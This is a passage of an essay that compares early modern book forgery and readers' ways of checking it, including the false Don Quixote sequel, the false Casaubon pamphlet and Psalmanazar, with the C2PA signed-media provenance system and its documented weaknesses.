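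Hylkema has identified about 300 Dutch forgeries, very few of which had a privilege. She suspects that most forgers did not apply because they feared official scrutiny. But only about three of the 300 would have had a privilege even if forgeries had them as often as other books, and many were political pamphlets that went out of date before an application could go through. Her argument is stronger for translations and works of scholarship, whose publishers applied more often.

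### Signed copies and stamped piracies

Some Dutch publishers signed every copy of an edition by hand. This protection did not depend on a court, and a pirate had to forge the signature on each copy, whereas one copied woodblock would serve for a whole edition. But a customer needed a genuine signature for comparison, and few had one. The inked initials on the Florentine Ovid show how easily someone could add handwriting to a false copy after printing.

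In France the government eventually put marks on the pirated books themselves. Paris booksellers held most of the valuable privileges, which the Crown had renewed for decades. Provincial booksellers had turned to piracy and held large stocks of pirated editions. On 30 August 1777 the royal council issued a group of decrees on the book trade. One allowed booksellers to sell the pirated copies they already owned if an inspector and a local guild officer stamped and signed them. Booksellers had two months to present their stock, after which the authorities could seize any unstamped pirated copy. Another decree let other booksellers apply to reprint a work once its privilege had expired.

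The stamp made a copy legal without correcting anything printed on it. A book from Rouen or Lyon with a false Paris imprint kept that imprint and gained a genuine official mark beside it. To get the mark, booksellers had to bring their pirated books to the authorities and let them count the copies, so the stamping records are now among the best evidence of what French pirates had in their warehouses.

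## How readers judged print, and why historians disagree

A skilled copyist could reproduce a printer's device, a decorative border or even a privilege, so readers who doubted a book had to look for other evidence. In their letters, handwritten notes and printed disputes, they asked who had sold the book, who vouched for it, whether it fitted what they already knew, and whether it agreed with other copies.

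### What readers checked

The seller's name was the quickest thing to check. The historian Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early modern readers approached a new book warily and judged it largely by the people who had made and sold it. He wrote that they considered piracy and plagiarism "routine hazards" (quoted in Neville, *Authorship, Book History, and the Effects of Artifacts*, 2021). Even an invented name could be informative, since readers knew what kind of book to expect under the name Pierre Marteau.

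But readers could not always judge a text by its bookseller, because the same name could appear on a bad text and a good one. In 1642 the London bookseller Andrew Crooke published *Religio Medici*, the physician Thomas Browne's reflections on his faith, without Browne's permission. Browne complained that the manuscript had been so corrupted before it reached the press that he could not acknowledge it as his own. The next year he published an authorised version, whose title described the earlier text as "imperfectly and surreptitiously printed". According to *The Circulation and Publication of Religio Medici*, a study of the book's early history, Crooke was the bookseller for that version too.

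Readers also asked who vouched for a book. The Royal Society, the scientific society founded in London in 1660, made vouching routine. One or more fellows read a new book and reported on it at a later meeting, and the Society might then enter the discovery in a register under the discoverer's name. It took this idea from the Stationers' Company, according to the reading notes in Whiki's *Johns 1998*. Fellows who had not read the book relied on the colleague who had. But learned societies could also be fictions. In the 1690s the bookseller John Dunton published answers to readers' questions from an "Athenian Society", which was really Dunton and a few friends.

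Readers who knew a subject could check a book's contents. In 1542 the German physician Leonhart Fuchs published a large illustrated book on plants, in which he attacked the Frankfurt printer Christian Egenolff for selling plant books full of "stupid errors". For example, Egenolff had used the same woodcut for two different plants, which anyone could confirm by turning the pages. Egenolff soon copied Fuchs's own pictures for an edition by Walther Ryff, one of the two men who had made up an imperial privilege in Strasbourg. When Fuchs protested, Egenolff replied that Fuchs had taken much of his text from other botanists.

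Fuchs wrote a second attack for the Frankfurt book fair of 1545. Neville reports that Egenolff's agents bought every copy on sale and presumably destroyed them, since none survives. Fuchs had to find another publisher and print it again. A rebuttal could help only readers who could get a copy, and a printer was well placed to make that difficult.

Travel books were harder to test, because few readers had been to the places described. Breen (2018), in *Made in Taiwan?*, describes an editor who tested the traveller instead. François Pyrard, a Frenchman, was shipwrecked in the Maldives in 1602, and an account of his adventures came out in 1611. A note in the next edition revealed that Pierre Bergeron had written it from Pyrard's conversation. Pyrard was always drunk, so Bergeron made him repeat each story on different occasions and kept only those that did not change. This would catch a muddled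 witness or a careless liar, but not a liar who had rehearsed.

Comparing copies was the most reliable test but often the least practical, because few customers had both the counterfeit and the original. Hylkema notes that buyers could tell the closest Dutch counterfeits from the originals only by putting them side by side, unless the publisher had explained where to look.

Some owners corrected imprints by hand. Notabilia, a Princeton University library blog, describes a poem dated 1698 on which the London collector Narcissus Luttrell changed the year. The Earl of Anglesey wrote in a history book dated 1675 that its author had given it to him on 19 December 1674. The printed dates were probably not meant to deceive, since the printer John Nichols later explained that a book not ready before November was normally dated the following year. The notes show that careful owners treated a printed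 date as something they could check and correct, but not that they suspected fraud.

Scholars could be slower to correct a date when it suited somebody's argument. The colophon of an early Oxford book gives the year 1468, eight years before William Caxton set up his press at Westminster. In 1664 Richard Atkyns, who wanted the Crown to control printing, used the book to argue that a king had brought the craft to England by having a workman named Corsellis bribed to leave Haarlem. Atkyns cited a manuscript at Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. Antiquaries searched for it, and in the meantime many accepted the story. The headstone of another Corsellis, buried in 1674, praised the workman as his supposed ancestor. In 1735 the Cambridge librarian Conyers Middleton argued that the printer had left an X out of the Roman numeral and that the true date was 1478, which bibliographers now accept.

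### The other *Don Quixote*

In 1614 a second part of *Don Quixote* appeared with a Tarragona imprint. Miguel de Cervantes had published the first part in 1605 and was still writing his own sequel. The title page named the author as Alonso Fernández de Avellaneda, a pseudonym whose owner nobody has convincingly identified. The book did not claim to be by Cervantes, so it was not strictly a forged attribution. But it continued his story with his characters, and a buyer who wanted the promised second part could easily have bought this one by mistake. Some bibliographers think the imprint was also false and that a Barcelona shop printed the book.

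The church authorities in Tarragona licensed the false sequel after considering whether it offended against religion or morals. It was not their job to ask whether Avellaneda had any right to the characters. Cervantes had already made fun of people who expected more from a licence. His joke depends on readers knowing that licensed books could be false. Johns, in *Piracy* (2009), quotes the speech from the first part in which Don Quixote defends his tales of chivalry by asking of books printed with a royal licence and approved by officials, "can they possibly be a lie"?

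Cervantes exposed Avellaneda's sequel in his own second part of 1615. Two travellers at an inn show Don Quixote the false book, and he finds fault with its preface, its Aragonese turns of phrase and the name of his squire's wife, which Avellaneda gives as Mari Gutiérrez instead of Teresa Panza. But Cervantes had himself used the name Mari Gutiérrez in 1605, so a careful reader who compared the two sequels with the first part would have found Avellaneda's source. Cervantes may have forgotten this, or he may have been joking.

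Avellaneda had sent Don Quixote to Zaragoza, so Cervantes's hero then decides to go to Barcelona instead, to prove the other book false. There he visits a printing house and finds the workmen correcting the false sequel. Later he meets a character from that book and has him declare before a magistrate that the Don Quixote he knew was someone else. Cervantes finally kills his hero, partly to prevent further sequels. This was an effective answer, but only a living author with a popular book to finish could give it.

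### A French pamphlet under Isaac Casaubon's name

Isaac Casaubon, a French Protestant and one of the best Greek scholars in Europe, moved to England in 1610 and died there in 1614 under the patronage of James I. *The originall of idolatries* appeared in London in 1624, with Casaubon named on the title page as its author and Abraham Darcie as its translator from French. The book traced the Catholic Mass to pagan rites established by Numa Pompilius, a legendary king of early Rome.

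The king took offence, had the people responsible punished, and encouraged Casaubon's son Meric to reply. Meric wrote *The Vindication or Defence of Isaac Casaubon* in a few days, weeks after the false book appeared. The king's printers issued the *Vindication* the same year in English, Latin and French, according to the Grub Street Project's *Publications of Meric Casaubon*. The table lists Meric's main checks and who else could have made them.

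| What he checked | What he found | Who could have repeated the check |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The author attacked Lent, church music and the ranks of the clergy, all of which the Church of England kept and Isaac Casaubon approved | Readers of Casaubon's Latin works |
| Manner | The author abused his opponents, while Casaubon argued mildly | Readers of Casaubon's Latin works |
| Learning | The author invented a heretic called "Marcosus" out of the name for the followers of Marcus, and had Numa's priests saying Mass 700 years before Christ | Anyone with some church history |
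| References | The author cited his own "Ecclesiastical Commentaries", which Casaubon never wrote | Scholars who knew his publications |
| Private papers | Casaubon's handwritten list of his works omitted the book, and his diary praised English services | His family |
| The French edition | Someone had put Casaubon's name and a new date on an old anonymous book | Anyone who could find an unaltered copy |

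Meric also noted that the French edition was dated 1607, when his father was living in Paris. That year the king of France stopped the printing of another book by Casaubon, although it did not carry his name. Casaubon would hardly have risked a violent attack on the Mass in the same city, and if he had, his Catholic enemies would surely have mentioned it.

The physical evidence would be the most decisive but is now the hardest to check. Meric admitted he had seen the French edition only once. A note to Darcie at the end of the *Vindication*, signed "C.", dates the original to three years before Casaubon's birth, which would put it in 1556. Modern cataloguers have not traced a French original, according to the Bodleian's record of a later reprint. Even so, the errors and the doctrine make it very unlikely that Casaubon wrote the book.

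Darcie's edition appeared to have official authority, though there is no evidence that it was licensed. The dedication to Prince Charles suggested royal patronage, and Meric told the prince that the pamphlet might otherwise "pass through all men's hands" under the prince's authority. The authorities then withdrew it, but in 1630 Stephen Ofwod published it again in Amsterdam as *The originall of popish idolatrie*. According to the new title page, the book had been called in "upon misinformation" and was now "reprinted with alowance". The page did not identify who had allowed the reprint, and English licensers had no power in Amsterdam. Although the fraud had been exposed within weeks, a publisher could still present the exposure as a mistake six years later.

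Meric thought that any learned person would recognise the fraud on a first reading. But the book was in English, and he complained that the "unlearned multitude" had snatched it up and were praising it. He expected some Puritans to suspect him and his father of Catholic sympathies because he disowned it. If he was right, these readers cared more about which side a book supported than about who had written it. His description is hostile, though, and none of the buyers left their own account.

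### The man from Formosa

George Psalmanazar probably came from the south of France, but nobody knows his real name. As a young man he was passing himself off as Japanese when he met Innes, chaplain to a Scottish regiment. *A Saintly Impostor*, a newspaper article of 1927, describes how Innes asked him to translate a passage of Cicero into Japanese. A few days later Innes pretended to have lost the translation and asked for another, which differed greatly from the first. Instead of exposing him, Innes suggested that he claim to come from Formosa, now Taiwan, because even fewer people in Europe could contradict him.

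Innes had used the same test as Pyrard's editor. The test worked because Psalmanazar had not prepared, and he did not make that mistake again. Breen reports that Psalmanazar's invented Formosan language was consistent enough to fool some language scholars throughout the nineteenth century.

The Bishop of London became Psalmanazar's patron, and Psalmanazar translated the Church's catechism into Formosan. The 1797 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica says the translation was "examined, approved, and laid up as a valuable MS". The examiners had no genuine Formosan text for comparison and presumably could not read the language, so it is hard to see what they could have tested. Their approval gave the bishop's authority to Psalmanazar's story without adding any evidence.

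Psalmanazar published *An Historical and Geographical Description of Formosa* in 1704. He wrote that Formosan gentlemen sucked blood from a viper at breakfast, that priests sacrificed children in enormous numbers, and that the island belonged to Japan. In fact, China had ruled it since 1683. The Dutch had earlier held part of it for nearly forty years, and one of their missionaries had published a description. Psalmanazar said that the missionary was wrong, and as a supposed native he could claim to know better than any visitor.

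He also appeared before the Royal Society, with Isaac Newton presiding, where one listener privately noted that he looked like "a young Dutch-man". Taiwan Insight's *George Psalmanazar and the fake history of Taiwan* (2021) describes how several scholars checked his story. Hans Sloane asked Jean de Fontaney, a French Jesuit, to verify his journey to Europe, and Fontaney replied that nobody in Avignon knew a man called Psalmanazar. This was limited evidence, because he could have used another name there.

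The astronomer Edmond Halley tried hardest to expose Psalmanazar, using geography. In a well-known story, he asked whether the sun ever shone straight down the chimneys in Formosa, and Psalmanazar said no. Halley pointed out that it must, since the island lies partly in the tropics, and Psalmanazar answered that Formosan chimneys were crooked. This was a better test than the enquiry in Avignon because it did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but Psalmanazar could always invent another detail to explain a contradiction.

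According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, objections from Halley and the physicians Richard Mead and John Woodward only made people think better of Psalmanazar, because the three men had a reputation for doubting revealed religion. On this account, some of the public judged the critics' piety rather than their arguments. The entry appeared more than ninety years later and may repeat Psalmanazar's own explanation, so it is weak evidence of what people thought in 1704.

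Scholars suspected Psalmanazar almost immediately, but his reputation collapsed more slowly. In 1711 *The Spectator* printed a mock advertisement for an opera in which he would play a man eating his own children. His full confession was published in 1764, a year after his death and sixty years after the book, and he still withheld his real name. Meanwhile, his alphabet had continued to appear in books about languages. He had also become a hack writer, and after the printer Samuel Palmer died he finished Palmer's *General History of Printing* (1732).

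The University of Cambridge quotes Mark Nicholls, librarian of St John's College, who attributes the fraud's success to the public's appetite for stories of strange lands. This probably helped, since genuine travel books also contained marvels, and a reader who rejected every strange report would have rejected many true ones.

### Dictionaries of disguised authors

By the late seventeenth century, scholars were compiling reference books that matched false names to real authors. Adrien Baillet, librarian to a family of Paris magistrates, published *Auteurs déguisez* ("Disguised Authors") in 1690. He listed many assumed names and discussed writers' reasons for using them, including fear of punishment and shame at a humble birth.

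Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, published a catalogue of anonymous and pseudonymous books in 1674 and kept enlarging it with information from other scholars. The expanded version, *Theatrum anonymorum et pseudonymorum*, came out in 1708, nine years after his death. A reader who suspected a book could look it up and use what other scholars knew about it.

These works helped most with learned books, the kind that interested their scholarly compilers, and often only years after a book came out. They also focused on authors, so they were little help with an invented bookseller such as A. Moore.

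A reference book could also spread a mistake, because other compilers trusted it, and this still happens. Wilson and Lesser (2025), in *The Politics of Book History Then and Now*, describe how the English Short Title Catalogue, the standard record of early English printing, listed a printer named Rebecca Field as "Richard". Kate Ozment traced the error through numerous catalogues that had copied it.

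### Did print itself make texts reliable?

Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the classic account of how print affected knowledge. Scribes made new mistakes each time they copied a text, so readers in different cities often had different versions. A printed edition gave hundreds of people nearly the same text, with the same page numbers. One of them could report an error on a particular page, others could confirm it, and the publisher could correct the next edition. Eisenstein called this quality fixity. Mistakes also spread faster in print, but readers could identify and discuss the same mistake.

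Quarrels among botanists are an example of this process. The Italian Pietro Andrea Mattioli wrote that broomrape, a parasitic plant, could kill its neighbours without touching them. The Englishman William Turner replied in *A New Herball* (1551) that its roots strangled those of other plants. Anyone who had both books and could find broomrape growing could check which claim was right.

Johns argued that printing did not by itself make texts fixed or reliable. As Neville summarises him, fixity exists only when people recognise it and act on it. Readers faced unauthorised editions, altered texts and false names, so a printed book was no more trustworthy than the people behind it. Booksellers' customs, licences and the Royal Society's procedures had to create the trust that Eisenstein credited to the press. Johns drew much of his evidence from accusations of piracy and theft, which he took as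 a sign of how uncertain print seemed at the time.

Neville objects that most of this evidence comes from the later seventeenth century and from authors who cared about their reputations, so it cannot explain the first century of English printing. A small *Herball* of 1525 had no named author, and the Stationers' Company did not yet have its royal charter, but the book sold well and other printers reissued it. She argues that the printed book and its publisher could carry authority without an author, which she calls the "stationer-function". She also thinks historians have taken authors' complaints too literally, since Fuchs called Egenolff a thief partly to promote himself, and botanists normally compiled from earlier books.

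Neville also criticizes Johns for using "piracy" to cover many kinds of impropriety, including plagiarism. She distinguishes copying a bookseller's edition from claiming to have written another person's text. Johns traced the trade's use of "pirate" to a bishop of Oxford who complained about London booksellers in 1674, but Neville points out that the dictionary entry he cited credits it to a London bookseller, John Hancock, in 1668. Hancock was worried about property, and she thinks Johns mistook a commercial dispute for one about civility. Eisenstein had similarly complained that Johns's definition of piracy covered almost everything printed without specific permission.

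Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar, thinks printing was even more revolutionary than Eisenstein claimed, but that she and her critics focused too much on books. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, certificates that remitted punishment for sins. In 1499 and 1500 a single printer produced 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat. The indulgences had blanks for the buyer's name and the date, and Stallybrass argues that printing's most radical effect was to make people write by hand.

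His example also partly supports Johns. Every copy of an indulgence had the same printed words, but the form was worth nothing to the buyer until it was filled in. A German woodcut that Stallybrass describes shows a preacher holding up a papal document with five seals while a clerk hands out sealed forms. However accurate the printing was, the buyer still had to trust the preacher, the clerk and the seals.

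Studying how errors disappeared could help to decide between Eisenstein and Johns. If Eisenstein is right, corrections should accumulate whoever makes them, and printed errors should disappear faster than errors in manuscripts. A historian could follow a set of known mistakes through successive editions and record who corrected each one. The wrong Oxford date lasted at least seventy years after Atkyns made it famous, which is slow, but scholars eventually rejected the convenient story because of an argument based on a printed numeral. The Lyon printers who used Aldus Manutius's list of errors to correct their counterfeits also fit Eisenstein's account, though she was thinking of corrections made for more honest purposes.

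If Johns is right, readers should judge the same text differently when it has a different name on it. The false Casaubon is close to a test of this. The French pamphlet was obscure when it was anonymous, but under Casaubon's famous name it found eager buyers and angered a king. It had also moved to another country and language, which might explain some of the difference. Spinoza's *Tractatus* is a cleaner comparison because the 1673 octavo has one text and five title pages. Early owners' notes in the surviving copies might show whether the names Heinsius and Villacorta changed how anyone read it.

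Neville's argument would gain support if anonymous books sold as well as signed ones of the same kind, price and date. But sales alone would not show whether buyers trusted the anonymous books, since someone might buy a cheap *Herball* because they couldn't get a better one.

In these cases, Johns better explains the first months of a fraud, and Eisenstein better explains the long run. Halley had good arguments against Psalmanazar in 1704, but his reputation for irreligion apparently weakened them, while a bishop's support helped Psalmanazar. Over the following years, travellers' reports and maps kept accumulating, and it no longer mattered who had vouched for Psalmanazar.

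Most of this evidence comes from a small group of educated people. Luttrell and Anglesey were collectors, Sloane and Halley belonged to the Royal Society, and Meric Casaubon could quote the Church Fathers. A reader's note survives only if the reader could write and a library preserved the copy. Cheap pamphlets, which poorer people were more likely to buy, often wore out or ended up as waste paper. Johns's wary reader may therefore have been typical only of the people who left records.

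The evidence about ordinary buyers comes mainly from other people's complaints. Daniel Defoe wrote in 1704 that a man who "tells a Lye in Print" deceives the whole world, which suggests he thought many people believed what they read. Meric Casaubon wrote that the public bought new religious pamphlets as children buy dolls and toys. Casaubon was angry about one book, and some of the buyers he despised may have doubted its title page but enjoyed its attack on the Pope.

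## How signed provenance works and how it can fail

A reader in 1700 who doubted a name on a title page had to ask around, compare copies or wait for someone to expose the fraud. A digital signature lets software check a name almost at once. The main system for signing pictures, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded in 2021, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. C2PA writes the technical rules and calls the signed records Content Credentials. Adoption is voluntary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera that could sign its pictures.

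### One photograph from camera to news site

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera first writes a list of statements about the picture, called assertions, which might include the camera model, the date and a small copy of the image. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion and requires two in every record: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a code that ties the record to the picture.

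The code is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. A common formula, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of a photograph alters its hash just as completely. The number of possible hashes has 78 digits, so in practice nobody can produce a second picture with the same hash.

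The camera then hashes each statement and gathers the hashes into a summary called the claim. It signs the claim with a secret key, a very long number stored in the camera. The matching public key accompanies the record. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the secret key produced the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

If a forger adds a boat to the street, the picture's hash changes and no longer matches the hash in the record. If the forger writes the new hash into the record, that statement no longer matches the claim. If the forger corrects the claim too, the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the secret key.

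A public key is just a number, so a certificate is needed to show whose it is. The certificate is a short signed document in which an organisation called a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a particular product. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity to a browser. Checking software accepts only certificates that lead back to an authority on its trust list. C2PA introduced its own list in January 2024 and intended it for devices and programs, so the signature on the flood picture identifies a camera model but not the photographer.

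Photographers can add their identity through extensions to the system, but some have good reason not to. The World Privacy Forum points out that not all creators want viewers to know who they are, and that companies using C2PA could override the standard's privacy guidance.

A product has to go through C2PA's evaluation before an authority issues it a certificate, which includes a grade for the product's security. To get the evaluation started quickly, C2PA at first let makers themselves assert that they met the requirements, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025).

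Certificates expire, so the camera also needs proof of when it signed. A time-stamping service signs a statement that the record existed at a certain moment. An offline camera cannot contact the service, but someone can add the time-stamp later if the certificate has not expired.

At the newspaper, a photo editor crops and brightens the picture. The editing program checks the camera's record and notes the result. It then writes a new record that lists the changes, gives the camera's picture as the source, and contains a hash of the edited version. It signs the new record with its own key and keeps the old one alongside.

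The edited file does not usually contain the original picture, so a reader's software cannot recompute its hash. The software has to rely on the editing program's note that the camera's record was valid. The reader therefore depends on the makers of both the camera and the editing program.

A photo editor may need to remove information for safety, such as the location of a witness's house. C2PA's rules let a program delete a statement but not rewrite it, and the program must log the deletion. It can't delete the list of actions or the hash.

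If someone crops a picture in a program that does not support C2PA, the picture no longer matches its record. That person can still open it in a supporting program and sign a new record, which will not mention the crop. According to C2PA's plain-language guide, the new signer is also responsible for the crop.

The newspaper's publishing system adds the last signature. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* explains that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, keeps a list of verified news publishers that works with C2PA. Software that uses this list can confirm that the newspaper itself signed the picture.

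A reader who opens the picture in supporting software sees the result of these checks. The documentation on Docs.rs for a program that checks C2PA records lists three outcomes. "Invalid" means the record failed. "Valid" means the hashes and the signature match. "Trusted" means the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list. The difference between valid and trusted matters because anyone can make a key and a certificate at home, much as any printer could call himself Pierre Marteau.

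### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature with a trusted certificate proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the signed parts of the file since. It does not prove that the statements in the record are true. C2PA's guide says this and adds that provenance alone cannot establish whether a picture is accurate.

The camera's record of the flood may be accurate even if somebody staged the scene. The newspaper may also sign the picture with a caption that names the wrong town. The signature then proves that the mistake is the newspaper's, which may help a reader who wants to complain, but the picture is still misleading.

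A signature may not cover everything in a file. C2PA's technical rules let a camera leave some information, such as the location, out of the hash so that a photographer can remove it later. The guide omits this exception and says that any change to a file, however small, would break the match with its record. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that someone could substitute a false location without breaking the signature, and that a certified checker displayed it. They think additional signatures would let photographers remove such details without leaving them unprotected.

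Even so, a signed record is much harder to counterfeit than an imprint or a privilege. The pirate who copied Jacob Cats's *Self-stryt* could reproduce its privilege along with the poem. If a forger moves the flood picture's record to another photograph, the record fails the check because its hash matches only the flood picture. An exact copy of the signed file passes wherever it appears, as it should, because it is the same picture.

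### Finding a lost record

Websites often lose a picture's provenance record when they make a smaller copy for display. C2PA therefore recommends using hidden watermarks and fingerprints to find a stored copy of the record.

A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image or sound that people cannot see or hear but a program can read. It can hold only a little information, often just an identifying number. Because the pattern is part of the image or sound itself, it usually survives when someone compresses the file or saves it in another format.

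To use a watermark this way, the signer stores a copy of the record in an online repository and puts the copy's ID number in the watermark. When someone later finds the picture without its record, software reads the number and fetches the stored copy. It then computes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record.

This comparison often fails for innocent reasons. If a website shrinks the flood picture, the picture's hash changes. The software can still show the original's record, but it cannot prove that nobody has altered the street in this version.

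A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from what a picture looks like, so similar pictures produce the same or nearly the same code. The signer stores the code in a database, not in the file, and anyone who later finds an unsigned copy can compute its code and search for a match. This resembles how bibliographers match damaged type, since both methods rely on features that nobody put there for identification. Online services already use fingerprints to find known illegal images and copyrighted videos.

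Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so C2PA recommends that a person look at any match. Watermarks also produce errors, and skilled attackers can remove or forge them. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), attackers can study a public watermark detector to learn how to defeat it, but if the company keeps the detector private, the public cannot check for the watermark.

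### Microsoft's sixty combinations

Young and colleagues also worked out on paper what a checker could conclude from all three methods together, by listing the attacks and errors that could affect each method and tracing their effects. They assumed that a company had made and signed the file on its own secure servers, and that its databases linked the record, the watermark and the fingerprint to one another.

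The attached record can match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results. For example, the software may find a watermark but no stored record for it, or fail to reach the detector. That makes 75 combinations, but some cannot occur, and the report lists 60. Of these, 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed.

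The table groups the 60 by the state of the attached record.

| Attached record | Combinations | High confidence | Low | Lowest | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the file | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not match | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

When the attached record matches the file, the result is high confidence regardless of the watermark and fingerprint results. The other four high-confidence results require a watermark that leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file exactly. A fingerprint never produces high confidence by itself. The second and third rows are identical, so a record that does not match its file is no more useful to the checker than a missing one.

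The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 does not mean that a checker will succeed a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect that, until more people use C2PA, most files will have no record, no watermark and no fingerprint match. They also say that their list is incomplete, and dividing up the errors differently would change the total.

The report recommends showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the rest for investigators, who can weigh a doubtful fingerprint match against other evidence. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would also leave viewers with no information about most files. The report acknowledges that this may become a problem if people start to distrust anything without a record.

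### Why ordinary cameras cannot reach high confidence

In Microsoft's analysis, signing works best when a company signs pictures its own AI service has just made. The company controls every step, so it can be sure that its statements are correct as well as unaltered. The flood photograph is a harder case. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera working offline cannot give high-confidence results.

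Signed provenance can fail because the signing program and the secret key are inside a device that somebody else owns. On most personal computers the owner can alter any program, including one that writes provenance records. The hardware may stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using it. That program could then put a genuine signature on a false statement, and the signature would pass the check in a viewer's software.

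A maker can reduce the risk with a secure enclave, a sealed part of the chip that the owner cannot tamper with. The maker must also protect the path from the sensor to the enclave, or someone could get the enclave to sign a picture that did not come through the lens. Current phones come closest to this protection, because they can detect some kinds of tampering and confirm that the signing program is unmodified. Some expensive cameras also have secure chips. Personal computers are the hardest to secure, and many of their programs would need major redesign.

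C2PA puts a security grade in the certificate so that software can treat a picture from a well-protected phone differently from one signed on an ordinary laptop. When the report appeared, C2PA had no guidance on how to show the grades to viewers, so one website might display a low-grade record and another might hide it.

People who most need to prove what they saw may get the lowest grades. Someone filming police violence during an internet shutdown cannot use an online signing service, and may own only a cheap phone. Young and colleagues want secure devices to become widely available for this reason, but that will not help anyone recording now.

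### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. They describe these attacks as scenarios and do not estimate how often anyone has tried them.

Someone could discredit the flood photograph by making a trivial change to it with an AI editing tool, which would sign an accurate record of the edit. If a website reduced that record to a label such as "AI-generated", viewers might conclude that the flood never happened. Stricter signature checks would not prevent this, because every signed statement is true. The report suggests that websites show a small copy of the original picture and mark the area that changed, so viewers can see how little the AI tool did.

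In the opposite attack, someone removes the honest record from an AI-generated image and obtains a new record that presents the image as a photograph. This is harder because the attacker needs a key with a trusted certificate. Once the theft or misuse of the key is known, checkers can update their lists and reject the image. Until then, even a careful checker may accept it.

A real photograph can also carry a false date. Cameras have long stored the date and other details in files without signing them, so anyone can edit them. Someone could present a photograph of an old flood as today's, much as Thomas Pavier's Shakespeare quartos of 1619 carried dates from years earlier. Young and colleagues advise checkers to ignore unsigned details, but worry that new laws requiring websites to display any provenance data in a standard format will encourage people to rely on them.

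A forger can also paste the Content Credentials symbol into the picture itself. This is no harder than copying Aldus's dolphin was, and it fools only viewers who do not know that a genuine symbol leads to a record.

### Omission, stripping, dishonest signing and compromised signers

Four failures can leave a viewer without reliable information. The table shows what verification software reports for each and what might fix it.

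| Failure | What happened | What the software reports | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody made a record | No record | Evidence from outside the file |
| Stripping | A person or website removed the record | No record | A watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored copy |
| Dishonest signing | The rightful holder of the key signed false or misleading statements | Trusted | Knowledge of the signer, or other evidence about the picture |
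| Compromised signer | Somebody else gained use of the key | Trusted, until the issuer cancels the certificate and the software checks | Prompt cancellation and up-to-date checks |

Omission is by far the most common failure. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* counted 15 images with a record in a sample of 6,845. Most cameras cannot make a record, and many AI models that people run on their own computers do not add one, so a missing record is very weak evidence of anything. C2PA's guide answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. It explains that the system is optional and that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has a record.

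Stripping a picture's record leaves the same gap. If the watermark and fingerprint checks also find nothing, a viewer cannot tell whether the picture lost its record or never had one. Most stripping is probably innocent, since ordinary uploading and screenshots cause it. But anyone who wants to hide a picture's origin can remove the record just as easily.

A company that holds a genuine certificate can sign a misleading record without any technical attack. It can leave out an inconvenient fact or attach a false date to a picture from its archive, and the signature will be valid because the company did sign. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, found that an image can have both a valid record that doesn't mention AI and a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. In their test of 3,500 images, comparing the two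 exposed the contradiction every time. That test depends on a surviving watermark. A staged photograph would have none, so viewers would have to decide whether they trust the signer, as C2PA intends.

When a signer is compromised, the person or company named in the certificate may be honest, but somebody has stolen the key or found a way to make the device sign what it should not. The issuer can then revoke, or cancel, the certificate, as happened with a Nikon camera in 2025. Revocation works only if the checking software looks for it, which C2PA's rules make optional.

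The reason is privacy. C2PA allows software to check for revocation only by asking about one certificate at a time, which could reveal what a person is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer software to download whole lists of revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but C2PA forbids this. In their tests, some certified checkers accepted files signed with revoked certificates, and two checkers could reach opposite conclusions about the same picture. They also found that certification relies mostly on what makers report about their own products and that nobody examines the code.

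Revocation also creates a problem for honest photographers. If a camera maker has to revoke a certificate, only pictures from before the compromise should remain valid. A trustworthy time-stamp would identify them. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace the time-stamp on a record without triggering a warning, so the date a checker displays may be wrong.

They conclude that C2PA meets none of its own security goals and that people should not yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Part of that conclusion assumes a forger with a compromised key. They do not dispute the underlying mathematics, and a forger without a usable key still cannot alter the protected pixels of a signed photograph undetected. The weaknesses in dates and locations are more worrying for news pictures, because exploiting them requires no stolen key and a real photograph with the wrong date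 or place can deceive people as effectively as a fake.

Records can also fail with age. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes a camera photograph whose record stays valid indefinitely. C2PA's 2025 paper adds that this requires a time-stamp, because without one the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues cite a picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections. The picture passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

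C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, and Google adopted some in its Pixel 10 Pro phone. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

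## What the history predicts for signed media

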